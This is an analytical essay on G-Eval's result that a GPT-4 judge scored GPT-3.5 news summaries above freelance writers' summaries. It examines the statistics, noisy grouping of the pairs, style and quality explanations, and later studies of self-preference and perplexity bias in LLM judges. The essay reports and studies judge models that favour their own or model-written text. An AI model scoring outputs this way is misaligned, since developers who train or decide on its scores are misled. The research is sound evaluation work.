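# G-Eval's finding that a GPT-4 judge scored GPT-3.5 summaries above human-written ones

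## Which summaries were compared, and how does G-Eval score them?

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) found that the language model GPT-4 gave higher average scores to news summaries by an older model, GPT-3.5, than to freelance writers' summaries of the same articles. GPT-3.5's average was higher even among the pairs where human readers had preferred the writer's summary.

Researchers call a language model that scores or compares texts a judge, and people who do the same work annotators. The finding drew notice because it suggested that a judge may favour text from a model similar to itself, which would matter a good deal if developers then trained models on the judge's scores. A team at Stanford and Columbia had collected the summaries and the human preferences for their own study, and Liu and colleagues at Microsoft supplied G-Eval, the method GPT-4 used to score the summaries.

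### The summaries

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak et al., 2023) examined whether the best language model of the day could summarise news as well as a person. The usual test collections could not settle this because their reference summaries were not written as summaries for general use. CNN/DailyMail uses the bullet points that accompany articles on the two news sites, and XSUM uses the bold opening of BBC stories. Annotators rated these references below the output of most automatic systems, so outscoring them is little evidence that a model can outscore a competent writer.

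So the team commissioned new summaries. They took 50 articles from each collection and hired six writers through the freelance marketplace Upwork, after a trial round of five articles. The writers had experience with blog posts, landing pages or product descriptions, and were not necessarily journalists. The team paid them $4 an article for what it estimated was 12 to 15 minutes of work, and asked them to write about 50 words, as if updating the readers of a newsletter. Three writers summarized each article.

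The other summary in each pair came from a model that Zhang and colleagues call Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The exact version is unclear, because Zhang and colleagues list it as "InstructGPT davinci v2" in their 2024 journal article, while Liu and colleagues call it text-davinci-003. OpenAI counted both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 as GPT-3.5, so the label "GPT-3.5 summary" is correct either way.

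Annotators' verdicts can shift with the length of a summary, so the team aimed for GPT-3.5 summaries of about 50 words. The model consistently exceeded word limits, so they asked it for 25. The GPT-3.5 summaries in the comparison averaged 52.0 words, and the writers' averaged 53.2.

The two sets still read very differently. A summary is extractive if it copies wording from the article, and abstractive if it rephrases. Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, had proposed two measures for this, and Zhang and colleagues applied both. Coverage is the share of the summary's words that belong to a span shared with the article. Density also takes the length of those spans into account, by squaring it:

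- coverage = (sum of span lengths) / (words in the summary)
- density = (sum of squared span lengths) / (words in the summary)

In an example from Grusky and colleagues, a ten-word summary contains two copied spans, of three and four words. Its coverage is 7/10, or 0.7, and its density is (9 + 16)/10, or 2.5. Because density uses the square of each span's length, one long copied passage raises it far more than the same number of words copied in short pieces.

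The gap in coverage looks modest, at 0.92 for the GPT-3.5 summaries and 0.81 for the writers', because anyone who summarises an article reuses many of its words. The gap in density is much larger, at 12.1 against 2.07. Dividing density by coverage shows, roughly, that the average copied word sat in a run of about 13 copied words in a GPT-3.5 summary and two or three in a writer's. Zhang and colleagues also examined ten random pairs by hand. In that small sample, the model sometimes copied an entire sentence and the writers never did, but both often merged material from several sentences into one.

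All six writers rephrased the source text, although nobody had told them to. Almost all the human summaries in this collection are therefore abstractive, while almost all the model's are extractive, which makes it hard for any later comparison to separate the effect of style from that of authorship.

One article in the study, about a Hermès handbag on sale for £140,000, illustrates the difference, although the model's version came from an earlier prompt that asked for three sentences. The model's summary describes the bag as pink, made to measure and set with rubies, and adds that it is a collector's item and an investment. The human writer starts with the brand's history, uses it to explain why experts think the bag is a good investment, and ends with the celebrities and royalty who carry such bags. Sensible readers could prefer either summary.

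### What the annotators preferred

Zhang and colleagues had six annotators compare the summaries, five newly recruited from Upwork and one who had written some of the original summaries. A qualifying round excluded candidates whose answers to control questions differed too much from the researchers' own. All six annotators judged the same 100 pairs without knowing which summary came from the model, and they could rate the two as equally good.

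They answered two questions about each pair. One asked for an overall preference, all things considered. The other asked which summary contained more facts, since the team suspected that rephrasing lets a writer pack more into 50 words. (Separate questions on coherence and relevance fell away after a pilot, in which annotators could not tell these apart from their overall preference.)

Overall, annotators were evenly split between the writers' summaries and the model's. The results did not support the suspicion about facts, since annotators found the more abstractive summary more informative 51.1% of the time, about what chance would produce.

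The agreement figures are more revealing than the averages. Krippendorff's alpha measures how much annotators agree beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On the question about facts, alpha was 0.32, which Zhang and colleagues describe as moderate. On overall preference it was 0.07, meaning the annotators disagreed 93% as much as expected by chance.

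The even split and near-zero alpha may have arisen because the summaries were so close in quality that everyone was guessing, or because each annotator had a steady taste and the tastes cancelled out. Zhang and colleagues favour a mixture: the model's summaries were close in quality to the writers', and annotators chose between them by stylistic preference, which was fairly consistent for each annotator from pair to pair.

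Their best illustration is annotator 1, who had also written summaries for the project. This person wrote abstractively, with a coverage of 0.86 and a density of 2.5, yet chose the far more extractive GPT-3.5 summary 57% of the time. Some of the rejected summaries may well have been annotator 1's own. People do not necessarily prefer to read what they would write themselves, and it is at least an open question whether the same is true of models.

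### How G-Eval produces a score

An annotator in that study saw two summaries side by side and picked one. In G-Eval, the judge instead receives an article with only one summary and rates that summary on a single criterion. The human-written and GPT-3.5 summaries are compared only afterwards, by their average scores.

Liu and colleagues' prompt begins with the task, which is to rate a summary of a news article on one metric. It includes the instruction to "keep this document open while reviewing", which makes sense only for a human reader. The criterion and its scale come next. Coherence is rated from 1 to 5, and its definition requires a summary to build from sentence to sentence into a connected body of information rather than a heap of related facts.

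A person writes those two parts, and the model writes the third by continuing from the line "Evaluation Steps:". For coherence, it produced three steps: find the article's main topic and key points, check whether the summary presents them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score. Liu and colleagues call this "auto chain-of-thought". The name is slightly misleading, because a chain of thought is normally a model's reasoning about a particular case, while these steps are instructions that stay the same for every summary.

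The article and the summary follow, and the prompt ends with a form containing the criterion's name, a colon and a blank. The form is for scores only, so the model fills in a digit without giving reasons.

A single digit is a crude measure. Liu and colleagues noticed that one value, such as 3, tended to dominate, and that the model gave whole numbers even when they asked for decimals, so a great many summaries tied. Their remedy was to look at how probable each digit was and take the weighted average:

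score = Σ p(s) × s

where s runs over the permitted scores and p(s) is the probability that the model answers s. If a model is torn between 3 and 4, the result lands somewhere between them.

GPT-4 did not return those probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues asked it each question 20 times with random sampling and used the share of each answer as its estimated probability. Suppose GPT-4 gives a rating of 4 in twelve of the runs, 3 in five and 5 in three. The estimated probabilities are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, and the final score is 0.60 × 4 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.15 × 5 = 3.90.

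With 20 samples, the score can change only in steps of 0.05, and it is somewhat noisy. The standard error in the example above is about 0.14, so a second batch of 20 answers could easily produce 3.8 or 4.0 for the same summary. Averaging over many summaries reduces this noise.

Sampling whole answers has one advantage over reading probabilities directly, in that it shows what the model wrote. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scoring the Wrong Question* that a scorer that uses only the probabilities of the permitted answers will return a number even when the model was about to write something else entirely.

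### Why the method drew attention

G-Eval mattered because its scores correlated with human ratings better than those of earlier automatic metrics. The main evidence comes from SummEval, which contains 100 news articles with 16 summaries each, each written by a different summarisation system (Chiang and Lee, *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, 2023). People had rated every summary for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

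Liu and colleagues measured how well the metric agreed with human ratings using Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same items. The correlation is 1 if the orderings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For each article, they ranked the 16 summaries by the metric's scores and again by the human ratings, then computed the correlation between the two rankings. They averaged these correlations over the articles.

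| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.128 | 0.115 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.165 |
| UniEval | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 | 0.474 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.440 | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.401 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.547 | 0.514 |

ROUGE-L, a long-standing metric, measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference. UniEval, the best metric before G-Eval, uses a much smaller language model trained specifically for evaluation. GPT-4 had no such training, yet its scores had a higher average correlation with human ratings (0.514 against UniEval's 0.474). The gap was largest for relevance and very small for coherence.

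The four GPT-4 entries in the table average 0.536, not the headline figure of 0.514. The May 2023 preprint by Liu and colleagues had a lower fluency entry, 0.455, but using it gives an average of 0.523, which doesn't match either. All three figures are higher than UniEval's, so the ranking doesn't change, but the third decimal isn't reliable.

Chiang and Lee recomputed G-Eval's correlations with human ratings, using the GPT-4 responses and code that Liu and colleagues had released, but could not reproduce the published figures. They also found that the released fluency prompt asked for a score from 1 to 3, although SummEval's human raters had scored from 1 to 5.

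When Liu and colleagues cut the prompt to a bare request to score each summary from 1 to 5, GPT-4 still did about as well as UniEval. The full prompt raised its correlation with human ratings by several hundredths, and the model-written steps account for only a little of that gain. Chiang and Lee repeated the test with the weaker ChatGPT and found that the steps helped on three criteria but hurt on fluency. They got a larger improvement by letting the judge explain itself, which G-Eval's form doesn't allow. When ChatGPT analysed the summary before rating it, its Pearson correlation with human coherence ratings, which compares the scores themselves rather than their order, rose from 0.45 to 0.635.

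G-Eval still spread, and its entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists 822 citations.

A correlation of about 0.5 is good for an automatic metric, but a judge and a human can still easily disagree about which of two summaries is better. The correlation was also measured on fairly easy material, since SummEval's summaries come from systems that predate large language models. *References Matter* (2025) reports that metrics which compare a summary with a reference generally correlate better with human ratings on SummEval than on a collection of newer, model-written summaries. *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 directly as judges and found that both beat the common metrics, but agreed less with people as the summaries got better and struggled to separate candidates of similar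 quality. The pairs from Zhang and colleagues, on which six people could barely agree, are close to the hardest case of this kind.

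## What did G-Eval find, and how much can the result show?

Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether their judge would prefer a language model's text to good human writing. They took the pairs from Zhang and colleagues and grouped them by whether the annotators had preferred the writer's summary, preferred the GPT-3.5 summary, or judged the two tied. Within each of the three groups, they averaged GPT-4's scores separately for the writers' summaries and the GPT-3.5 summaries, and they published the six averages as a bar chart.

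### Two comparisons in one chart

Liu and colleagues report that GPT-4 gave the writers' summaries higher scores when the annotators also preferred them. They also report that it always scored GPT-3.5's summaries above the writers'. These findings don't contradict each other, because the first compares the chart's bars for the writers' summaries with one another, and the second compares those bars with the ones for GPT-3.5.

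The statement about agreement compares writers' summaries with other writers' summaries. GPT-4 gave a higher average score to those in the writer-preferred group than to those in the model-preferred group, so its scores moved in the same direction as the annotators' preferences. This is mild evidence in the judge's favour. But the two groups contain different articles, and some of the difference could be because some articles are easier to summarise well.

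G-Eval compared GPT-3.5 and human-written summaries of the same articles within each of three groups. The GPT-4 judge gave the GPT-3.5 summaries a higher average score in all three, including the group where annotators had preferred the human-written summaries. This result made the analysis well known.

Both comparisons use group averages, so they don't show which summary GPT-4 scored higher in each pair. GPT-3.5 could have the higher average in a group even if GPT-4 scored the writer's summary higher in most pairs, as long as GPT-3.5 won its pairs by larger margins. Liu and colleagues do not report how many pairs went each way, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 preferred GPT-3.5's summary whenever people preferred the writer's.

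### The two explanations

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the pattern. One is that text from strong systems is inherently hard to judge, and they cite the annotators' very low agreement (an alpha of 0.07) as evidence. The other is that the model may apply the same criteria when it writes summaries as when it evaluates them, so it would give high scores to summaries written to fit those criteria.

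The difficulty of judging summaries cannot explain the pattern by itself. It makes scores noisier, but noise should help the human writers as often as it helps GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 scored higher all three times.

Shared criteria could produce a consistent lead that is not necessarily a bias, since a good editor also writes by the standards they apply to other people's work. It would be a problem only if the model's standards differed from those of its readers. The explanation also depends on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 having similar standards, because GPT-4 did not write the summaries. In a footnote, Liu and colleagues concede that the two models differ but say, without having tested it, that they should still behave similarly when generating text.

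They call the analysis preliminary and ask for more research, which seems right given how little of it they report.

### How large is the gap?

The chart's vertical axis runs only from 3.75 to 4.00, so all six averages fall within a quarter of a point. On this axis, the bar for an average of 3.95 would be twice as tall as the bar for 3.85, although the scores differ by less than 3%.

The chart's vertical axis spans 0.25 points, so no two bars can differ by more than that. For one summary, a difference of 0.25 means that five of GPT-4's 20 answers moved by one point.

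A small average difference can still be real if it holds across enough pairs. A standard error or significance test would help show whether it does, but Liu and colleagues report neither, nor do they give the group sizes. If the score difference within a pair had a standard deviation of 0.5, which is a guess, the average difference in a group of 33 pairs would have a standard error of about 0.09, and a lead of 0.1 would be hard to tell from zero. Over all 100 pairs, the standard error would be 0.05, and the same lead would start to look convincing.

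GPT-3.5's lead in all three groups is only modest evidence that GPT-4 tends to score its summaries above human-written ones. If GPT-4 had no tendency to score either kind higher in any group, GPT-3.5 would still lead in all three about one time in eight.

Liu and colleagues also do not state which criteria went into the averages. They may have used coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, or only some of them. Chiang and Lee noticed that the released fluency prompt uses a scale from 1 to 3, so the choice affects the highest possible score. If those fluency scores were averaged with the other three criteria, a perfect summary would get 4.5 rather than 5.

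G-Eval also does not explain how it turned six annotators' votes into one group per pair. It could have taken the majority, or it could have treated each vote as a separate comparison, which would put a pair that split three to three in two groups. Even a majority is weak evidence when annotators agree so little. If six people voted by tossing coins, with no option to declare a tie, 69% of pairs would still have a majority winner, usually by four votes to two.

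### What noisy sorting does

This uncertainty about the groups affects the most striking part of the finding. An example with invented numbers shows how.

Let q be +1 if the model's summary in a pair is really better and −1 if the writer's is, and let each happen equally often. Suppose that GPT-4's score for the model's summary, minus its score for the writer's, is

gap = 0.05 + 0.1q

This imaginary judge always adds 0.05 in the model's favour, but its scores also depend on quality. The model's summary scores 0.15 higher when it is the better one, and the writer's scores 0.05 higher when it is better, so the better summary gets the higher score in every pair.

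If annotators sort the pairs perfectly, the writer-preferred group contains only pairs with a gap of −0.05, and the writers lead there. Now suppose the annotators sort only 60% of pairs correctly. Four in ten pairs in the writer-preferred group are then pairs in which the model's summary was really better, and the group's average gap becomes

0.6 × (−0.05) + 0.4 × 0.15 = +0.03

GPT-3.5 now leads in the group where people "preferred the writer", although the judge never ranked a pair wrongly.

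| Pairs sorted correctly | Average gap, writer-preferred group | Average gap, model-preferred group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.05 | +0.15 |
| 82% | −0.01 | +0.11 |
| 75% | 0.00 | +0.10 |
| 60% | +0.03 | +0.07 |
| 50% (coin tosses) | +0.05 | +0.05 |

As the sorting gets worse, both groups drift towards the overall average of +0.05.

The annotators' agreement gives a hint of where the real data might fall in this table. If one summary in each pair is truly better, each annotator independently picks it with the same probability p, and nobody declares a tie, then alpha is roughly (2p − 1)². An alpha of 0.07 then implies that p is about 0.63. If each vote counted separately, the sorting would be about 63% correct, close to the 60% row. A majority of six such annotators would be right in about 82% of the pairs that had a majority.

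In this example, whether GPT-3.5 or the human writers score higher in the writer-preferred group depends on the voting rule, which Liu and colleagues did not report. A larger built-in tilt toward GPT-3.5 would keep it ahead under either rule. The assumptions are also generous to the annotators, because if their tastes simply differed, as Zhang and colleagues think, many pairs had no truly better summary for a vote to find.

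Noise alone would never put GPT-3.5 ahead. Without the constant 0.05, the average gap in the writer-preferred group would be −0.02 with 60% correct sorting and zero with random sorting. So if the pattern in the chart is more than chance, GPT-4 must have scored GPT-3.5's summaries higher on average, while the annotators as a panel split evenly. The result can show that overall difference. The further claim that GPT-4 favoured the model even where people favoured the writer adds little, because the groups may be so poorly sorted.

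A judge that favors one side when the panel's votes are evenly split isn't necessarily wrong either, because votes show which summary won but not by how much. If GPT-3.5 won its pairs by a wide margin and the human writers won theirs narrowly, GPT-3.5's summaries would be better on average despite the tied vote, and a good judge would give them a higher average score.

### Were the GPT-3.5 summaries simply better?

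Zhang and colleagues provide some direct evidence on this, because they also collected ratings of single summaries, which are closer to what G-Eval produces than pairwise votes are. As a quality check, they had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rate 100 of the writers' summaries. The workers rated faithfulness to the article as yes or no, and coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. The team compared these ratings with those it already had for the model's summaries and the original reference summaries.

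| Summaries | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance writers | 0.93 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci (GPT-3.5) | 0.98 | 4.26 | 4.40 |
| Original references | 0.64 | 3.59 | 3.45 |

The crowd workers put the model ahead on faithfulness and relevance, and the writers ahead on coherence. The gaps of 0.13 and 0.14 are small, but a gap of that size would fill more than half the height of G-Eval's chart. Ordinary human raters could have produced a similar lead for GPT-3.5, depending on the criteria. Whether GPT-4 agreed with the crowd also depends on which criteria the chart covers, which G-Eval doesn't report. They roughly agreed if the chart averages only relevance and consistency with the article, but disagreed if it shows only coherence.

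The model's ratings in this table are for different summaries than the ones GPT-4 scored. They come from the team's earlier benchmark, in which the prompt asked for three sentences on CNN/DailyMail articles and one sentence on XSUM articles. GPT-4 later scored 50-word summaries that the model wrote in response to a new prompt. A one-sentence summary has fewer chances to contain a mistake or be incoherent than a 50-word one.

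The carried-over figures also differ slightly from their source. Zhang and colleagues describe them as averages of the benchmark results, but plain averages of the two collections give 4.28 for the model's coherence and 4.44 for its relevance, rather than the printed 4.26 and 4.40. The figures for the reference summaries are slightly off too. The team may have averaged over only the articles that the writers summarised, which would be sensible. Either way, these ratings make it plausible that the model's summaries had real advantages, but they can't establish that the particular summaries in the chart did.

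In later work, human raters have also scored model summaries above human ones. In *References Matter*, three master's students in computational linguistics rated summaries of 48 documents without knowing whether a person or one of four language models had written each summary. They typically gave the models' summaries higher scores. The rankings also depended heavily on the criterion, with GPT-4o scoring highest for consistency and lowest for coherence and relevance.

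*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) found the opposite result. Crowd workers preferred human summaries to those of each of five recent models, with win rates between 0.66 and 0.90. When the same five models acted as judges, excluding each model's verdict on its own summaries, the human summaries won by slightly more, at 0.70 to 0.95. All the judges favoured the human summaries on informativeness and faithfulness, but several models' summaries matched or slightly beat them on coherence or conciseness. The study used newer judges and different summaries, so it can't show what GPT-4 did in 2023. But it shows that model judges can prefer human text when it is clearly better, so better quality is a plausible explanation when a judge scores model summaries higher, as in G-Eval.

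### Or did GPT-4 like the style?

The rival explanation is that GPT-4 favored a writing style. The GPT-3.5 summaries were much more extractive, so any preference for wording copied from the source would look like a preference for GPT-3.5 in the chart. Length is unlikely to explain the result, since the two sets were almost equally long.

*Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) offers some support for style as a cause. In its experiments, a range of language models judged human and model-written summaries. The judges preferred the model-written ones, and more strongly when the two texts shared less wording. They also preferred summaries by smaller models to human ones, and the researchers suspect that models share a stylistic marker despite differences in training. A writer who paraphrases and a model that copies will often share little wording, so this preference may be strongest in pairs like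 those G-Eval analyzed.

That experiment asked judges to choose between two summaries, and their choices also depended on the order of the summaries. G-Eval avoids this problem by scoring one summary at a time. But low overlap is an imperfect measure of style, because two summaries can also share few words when they report different facts, and one selection of facts may be better.

A more basic difficulty in separating merit from style is that copying a journalist's sentence is a stylistic choice that also helps avoid factual errors. Copying may be why the crowd workers found the model more faithful. A summary that does this deserves a high score for consistency, but a higher score for coherence is arguably undeserved if the judge gives it merely because the sentences sound like professional news prose.

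A better test would vary style separately from author. GPT-3.5 could rewrite its summaries as paraphrases, or some of the human writers could stay close to the article's wording, and people would rate every version. If GPT-4 favored summaries that copied the article's wording, whoever wrote them, style would be the better explanation.

### Which GPT-3.5 model wrote the summaries?

Which GPT-3.5 model wrote the summaries also matters for the idea of shared criteria. The two teams already named the model differently in their preprints, where Liu and colleagues called it text-davinci-003 and Zhang and colleagues called it "InstructGPT davinci v2".

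The name Zhang and colleagues used suggests that the summaries came from text-davinci-002. Their list includes "davinci v2", "curie v1" and "ada v1", whose version numbers match text-davinci-002, text-curie-001 and text-ada-001 in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a comparison of 30 models that does not include text-davinci-003. Cohere xlarge v20220609 and Anthropic-LM v4-s3 also have exactly the same names in both, so the two projects probably used the same set of models. Liu and colleagues used text-davinci-003 as their GPT-3.5 judge and may have assumed that the summaries came from it too. Zhang and colleagues released the summaries and their evaluation data, so checking those files could settle the question.

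OpenAI trained the two models differently, according to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023). It used supervised training to make text-davinci-002 imitate human-written examples and model outputs that human labellers had given the top score. It trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning, using rewards from a separate model trained on people's comparisons of texts.

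The shared-criteria explanation fits text-davinci-003 better than text-davinci-002, which seems more likely to have written the summaries. Text-davinci-003 was trained with reinforcement learning, which pushes a model's writing towards whatever the reward model scores highly, and GPT-4 might well score the same things highly. Text-davinci-002 was trained to imitate examples chosen partly for their human ratings, so its summaries could still meet some of the criteria GPT-4 uses.

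## Do judges favour their own text, or model-written text in general?

Liu and colleagues ran their analysis because they were concerned that a judge "may prefer the outputs generated by the LLM itself". But GPT-4 wrote none of the summaries it scored. GPT-3.5 wrote the model summaries, and the two models are linked only by an untested assumption in a footnote. The team also had a judge built on GPT-3.5, but they reported no scores from it for these pairs of summaries because GPT-4 was the better judge of summaries.

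G-Eval found that a GPT-4 judge scored GPT-3.5 summaries above those by freelance writers. Researchers often call this kind of result self-preference, but strictly that means a judge rates text from its own model higher than the quality warrants, and GPT-4 was rating a different model's text. The judge could have favoured text from a related model (same-family preference) or text by any language model over human text (a preference for model-written text). Either would raise the GPT-3.5 summaries' scores relative to the human ones, so this comparison can't distinguish them.

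### What comparison would separate them?

The test requires several models that both write and judge, as well as human text on the same material. In the invented example below, each figure is how often a judge picked a model's text over a person's.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Text by model A | 80% | 75% |
| Text by model B | 70% | 65% |

Judges A and B both pick model A's text more often than model B's. On average, they choose their own models' text 72.5% of the time (80% and 65%) and each other's text equally often (75% and 70%). There is therefore no self-preference here, although judge A's choices alone would look like it.

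With more models in the comparison, a same-family preference would mean that judges choose a model's text unusually often when it comes from a different model made by the same company. A general preference for model-written text would mean that every judge chooses it more often, whichever model wrote it. Calling that a bias also requires knowing how often people choose the model's text, because it may be better than the human's.

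G-Eval's chart covers one judge, GPT-4, and one summarizing model, GPT-3.5. Judge models from other companies could score the same pairs of summaries. If they gave GPT-3.5 a similar lead, the fact that it and GPT-4 both come from OpenAI would probably not be the reason.

### The early evidence for self-preference

Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, compared 20 evaluators built on six families of models, including BART, T5 and GPT-3. The same families wrote summaries of 500 articles from each of CNN/DailyMail and XSUM. These evaluators don't give a rating as GPT-4 does in G-Eval. They add up how probable the underlying model finds each word of the summary:

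score = Σ log p(word | article, earlier words of the summary)

Evaluators tended to give the highest scores to summaries from their own underlying model, especially when the size and fine-tuning also matched. Evaluators from the T5 family also scored T5 summaries higher than other evaluators did. Both patterns were weaker when the evaluator compared the summary with a human reference instead of the article.

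Some of this preference is nearly automatic, because a model writes a summary by choosing words to which it assigns high probability, and an evaluator built on that model gives higher scores to probable words. Shared training also mattered across model families, as T5 evaluators fine-tuned on XSUM scored BART models fine-tuned on XSUM above T5 models with no fine-tuning. Some evaluators also favoured longer summaries.

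Liu, Moosavi and Lin tried to check the scores against human ratings, but had too few rated summaries to draw a conclusion. Their results favour the self-preference and same-family readings, but their evaluators work quite differently from G-Eval. They didn't have the evaluators score human summaries, so the experiment can't test whether evaluators prefer model-written text in general.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) used models much closer to G-Eval's in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the small open model Llama 2 7B each summarised 1,000 articles from each of the same two news collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each model then judged its own summaries in pairwise comparisons against the other models' and the collections' human references. GPT-4 gave its own summary an average probability of 0.705 on XSUM and 0.912 on CNN/DailyMail. GPT-3.5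 averaged 0.582 and 0.431. Llama 2 was close to 0.5 on both, largely because it switched its answer 89% of the time when the order of the summaries changed.

GPT-4 may have written the best summaries, and Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for quality, but they argue indirectly that the judges favoured their own text. If GPT-4 gives its own summaries 0.7 against GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own 0.4 against GPT-4's, the total is 1.1. Two judges that scored quality the same way would give a total of 1. The totals in the experiment were above 1, so each judge scored its own summaries higher than the other judge scored them.

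Their main question was whether judges prefer their own text because they recognise it. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 500 XSUM articles to pick out its own summary from a pair. Its recognition score on XSUM rose from 0.535 to 0.896, and its self-preference score rose from 0.582 to 0.898. Across many such runs, the relationship between the two scores was nearly linear. The same relationship held for models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels.

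Panickssery and colleagues read the unrelated tasks as evidence that fine-tuning in itself had not distorted the relationship between recognition and preference. But after GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail to say which of two summaries had more vowels, its recognition and preference scores on that dataset were close, at 0.176 and 0.171. It may have learned to answer every question about two summaries in the same way, whether asked which one it wrote, which one it preferred or which had more vowels. That would also produce a linear relationship between the two scores, without recognition causing preference.

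In another experiment, they told the judge who had written each summary, sometimes falsely. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summary fell from 0.73 with correct labels to 0.32 with swapped ones. On CNN/DailyMail, it fell only from 0.94 to 0.89. So a label can sway GPT-4, but on CNN/DailyMail something in the text mattered far more. G-Eval's prompt did not include such labels.

In the part of the study most like G-Eval, which has received less attention, GPT-4 also rated summaries one at a time from 1 to 5, with the same probability weighting that G-Eval uses. The team then divided GPT-4's rating of its own summary by the sum of its ratings for that summary and the other writer's. A result of 0.5 means the ratings were equal, and a higher result means GPT-4 rated its own summary higher.

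| Writer of the other XSUM summary | GPT-4's own share of the two ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.510 |
| Claude 2 | 0.514 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.534 |
| Human reference | 0.596 |

GPT-4 rated summaries by GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 2 almost equally. A strong preference for its own model family should have put GPT-3.5 clearly ahead, unless Claude 2's summaries were better by enough to offset it. GPT-4 rated the human summaries only about two thirds as high as its own.

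GPT-4's low ratings of the human summaries here may have been fair, though they look like a preference for model-written text. These summaries were XSUM's own references, which Zhang and colleagues' annotators had also rated poorly. The freelance writers' summaries in G-Eval's data were much stronger.

### Do judges like text they find predictable?

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, added human votes. They used Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people had compared replies from two models, and had eight of those models judge the replies again. Their measure of bias is

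bias = P(judge picks its own reply | people preferred it) − P(judge picks the other reply | people preferred that one)

GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its reply, and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. The difference of 52.0 percentage points was the largest of the eight.

That number is hard to interpret because people had preferred GPT-4's reply in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs counted. If voters picked the worse reply one time in ten, GPT-4's reply would have been better in about 97% of the pairs, and nearly four in five of the votes against it would have been mistakes. A judge that always picked the better reply would then get a bias of about 0.78, well above GPT-4's. Sorting errors cause the same problem in G-Eval's three groups.

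The more useful part of the study is about perplexity, which measures how predictable a model finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per word)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens (words or parts of words). Wataoka and colleagues found that most of the judges they could test favoured low-perplexity replies, and four of the six did so more strongly than people did. When the researchers compared replies with similar gaps in perplexity, most judges showed little additional preference for their own. A model's own text is more predictable to it on average, so a preference for predictable text would look like self-preference.

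A preference for predictable text could explain G-Eval's result even if GPT-4 did not recognise the summaries as coming from a related model. Sentences copied from an article are easy to predict for a model that has just read it, and the GPT-3.5 summaries contained far more copied text than the human-written ones. Nearly any language model might therefore find them more predictable, but nobody has shown this for GPT-4 on those summaries. The perplexity analysis left out GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 because their perplexities were not available, and it covered only replies written by models. Its results fit a preference that extends to other models' text, but it did not test this against human writing.

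### What remains after controlling for bad judging?

A judge may also choose its own inferior answer because it is bad at judging that question. Someone who can't solve a maths problem will often struggle to mark solutions to it, and a judge with the same difficulty might guess, picking its own wrong answer about half the time. Earlier studies could have counted those guesses as self-preference.

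Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this. They took cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than some reference answer, and measured the probability that the judge would choose its own. Then they replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that was also worse than the same reference, and measured again:

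surplus = P(judge picks its own inferior answer) − P(judge picks another model's inferior answer)

The surplus is positive if the judge gives its own bad answers more credit than other models' bad answers. The news summary task reused the set-up of Panickssery and colleagues, and the other tasks came from later studies.

| Judge and task | Probability of picking its own inferior answer | Surplus, in points |
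|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | 49.2% | −17.8 |
| GPT-4, XSUM | 47.2% | −22.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, CNN/DailyMail | 46.8% | −22.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, XSUM | 50.0% | −19.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, following instructions | 43.5% | +22.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple-choice questions | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 |

On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries a 49.2% chance on average, but gave other models' inferior summaries about 67%. GPT-4 therefore showed no sign of self-preference on the news summaries, and if anything the reverse. Over all 37,448 comparisons in the study, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods had measured. Even with the control applied, some judges still showed clear self-preference on other tasks.

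I would not read the negative figures as modesty on GPT-4's part.

The other summaries came from newer models (Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B), which may have written better summaries than GPT-4 even when they lost to the reference. Roytburg and colleagues found that judges and their stand-ins had similar win rates across the whole study, but that doesn't rule out a difference in these two rows. The samples are also small, with 59 inferior GPT-4 summaries on CNN/DailyMail and 104 on XSUM.

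GPT-5 labelled the quality of the news summaries, using a prompt that the team had first checked against a small amount of human judgement. Its labels therefore determined which cases counted as another model's mistakes. If GPT-5 shares GPT-4's preferences, or also favours model-written text, the sample may leave out the cases where the bias is strongest.

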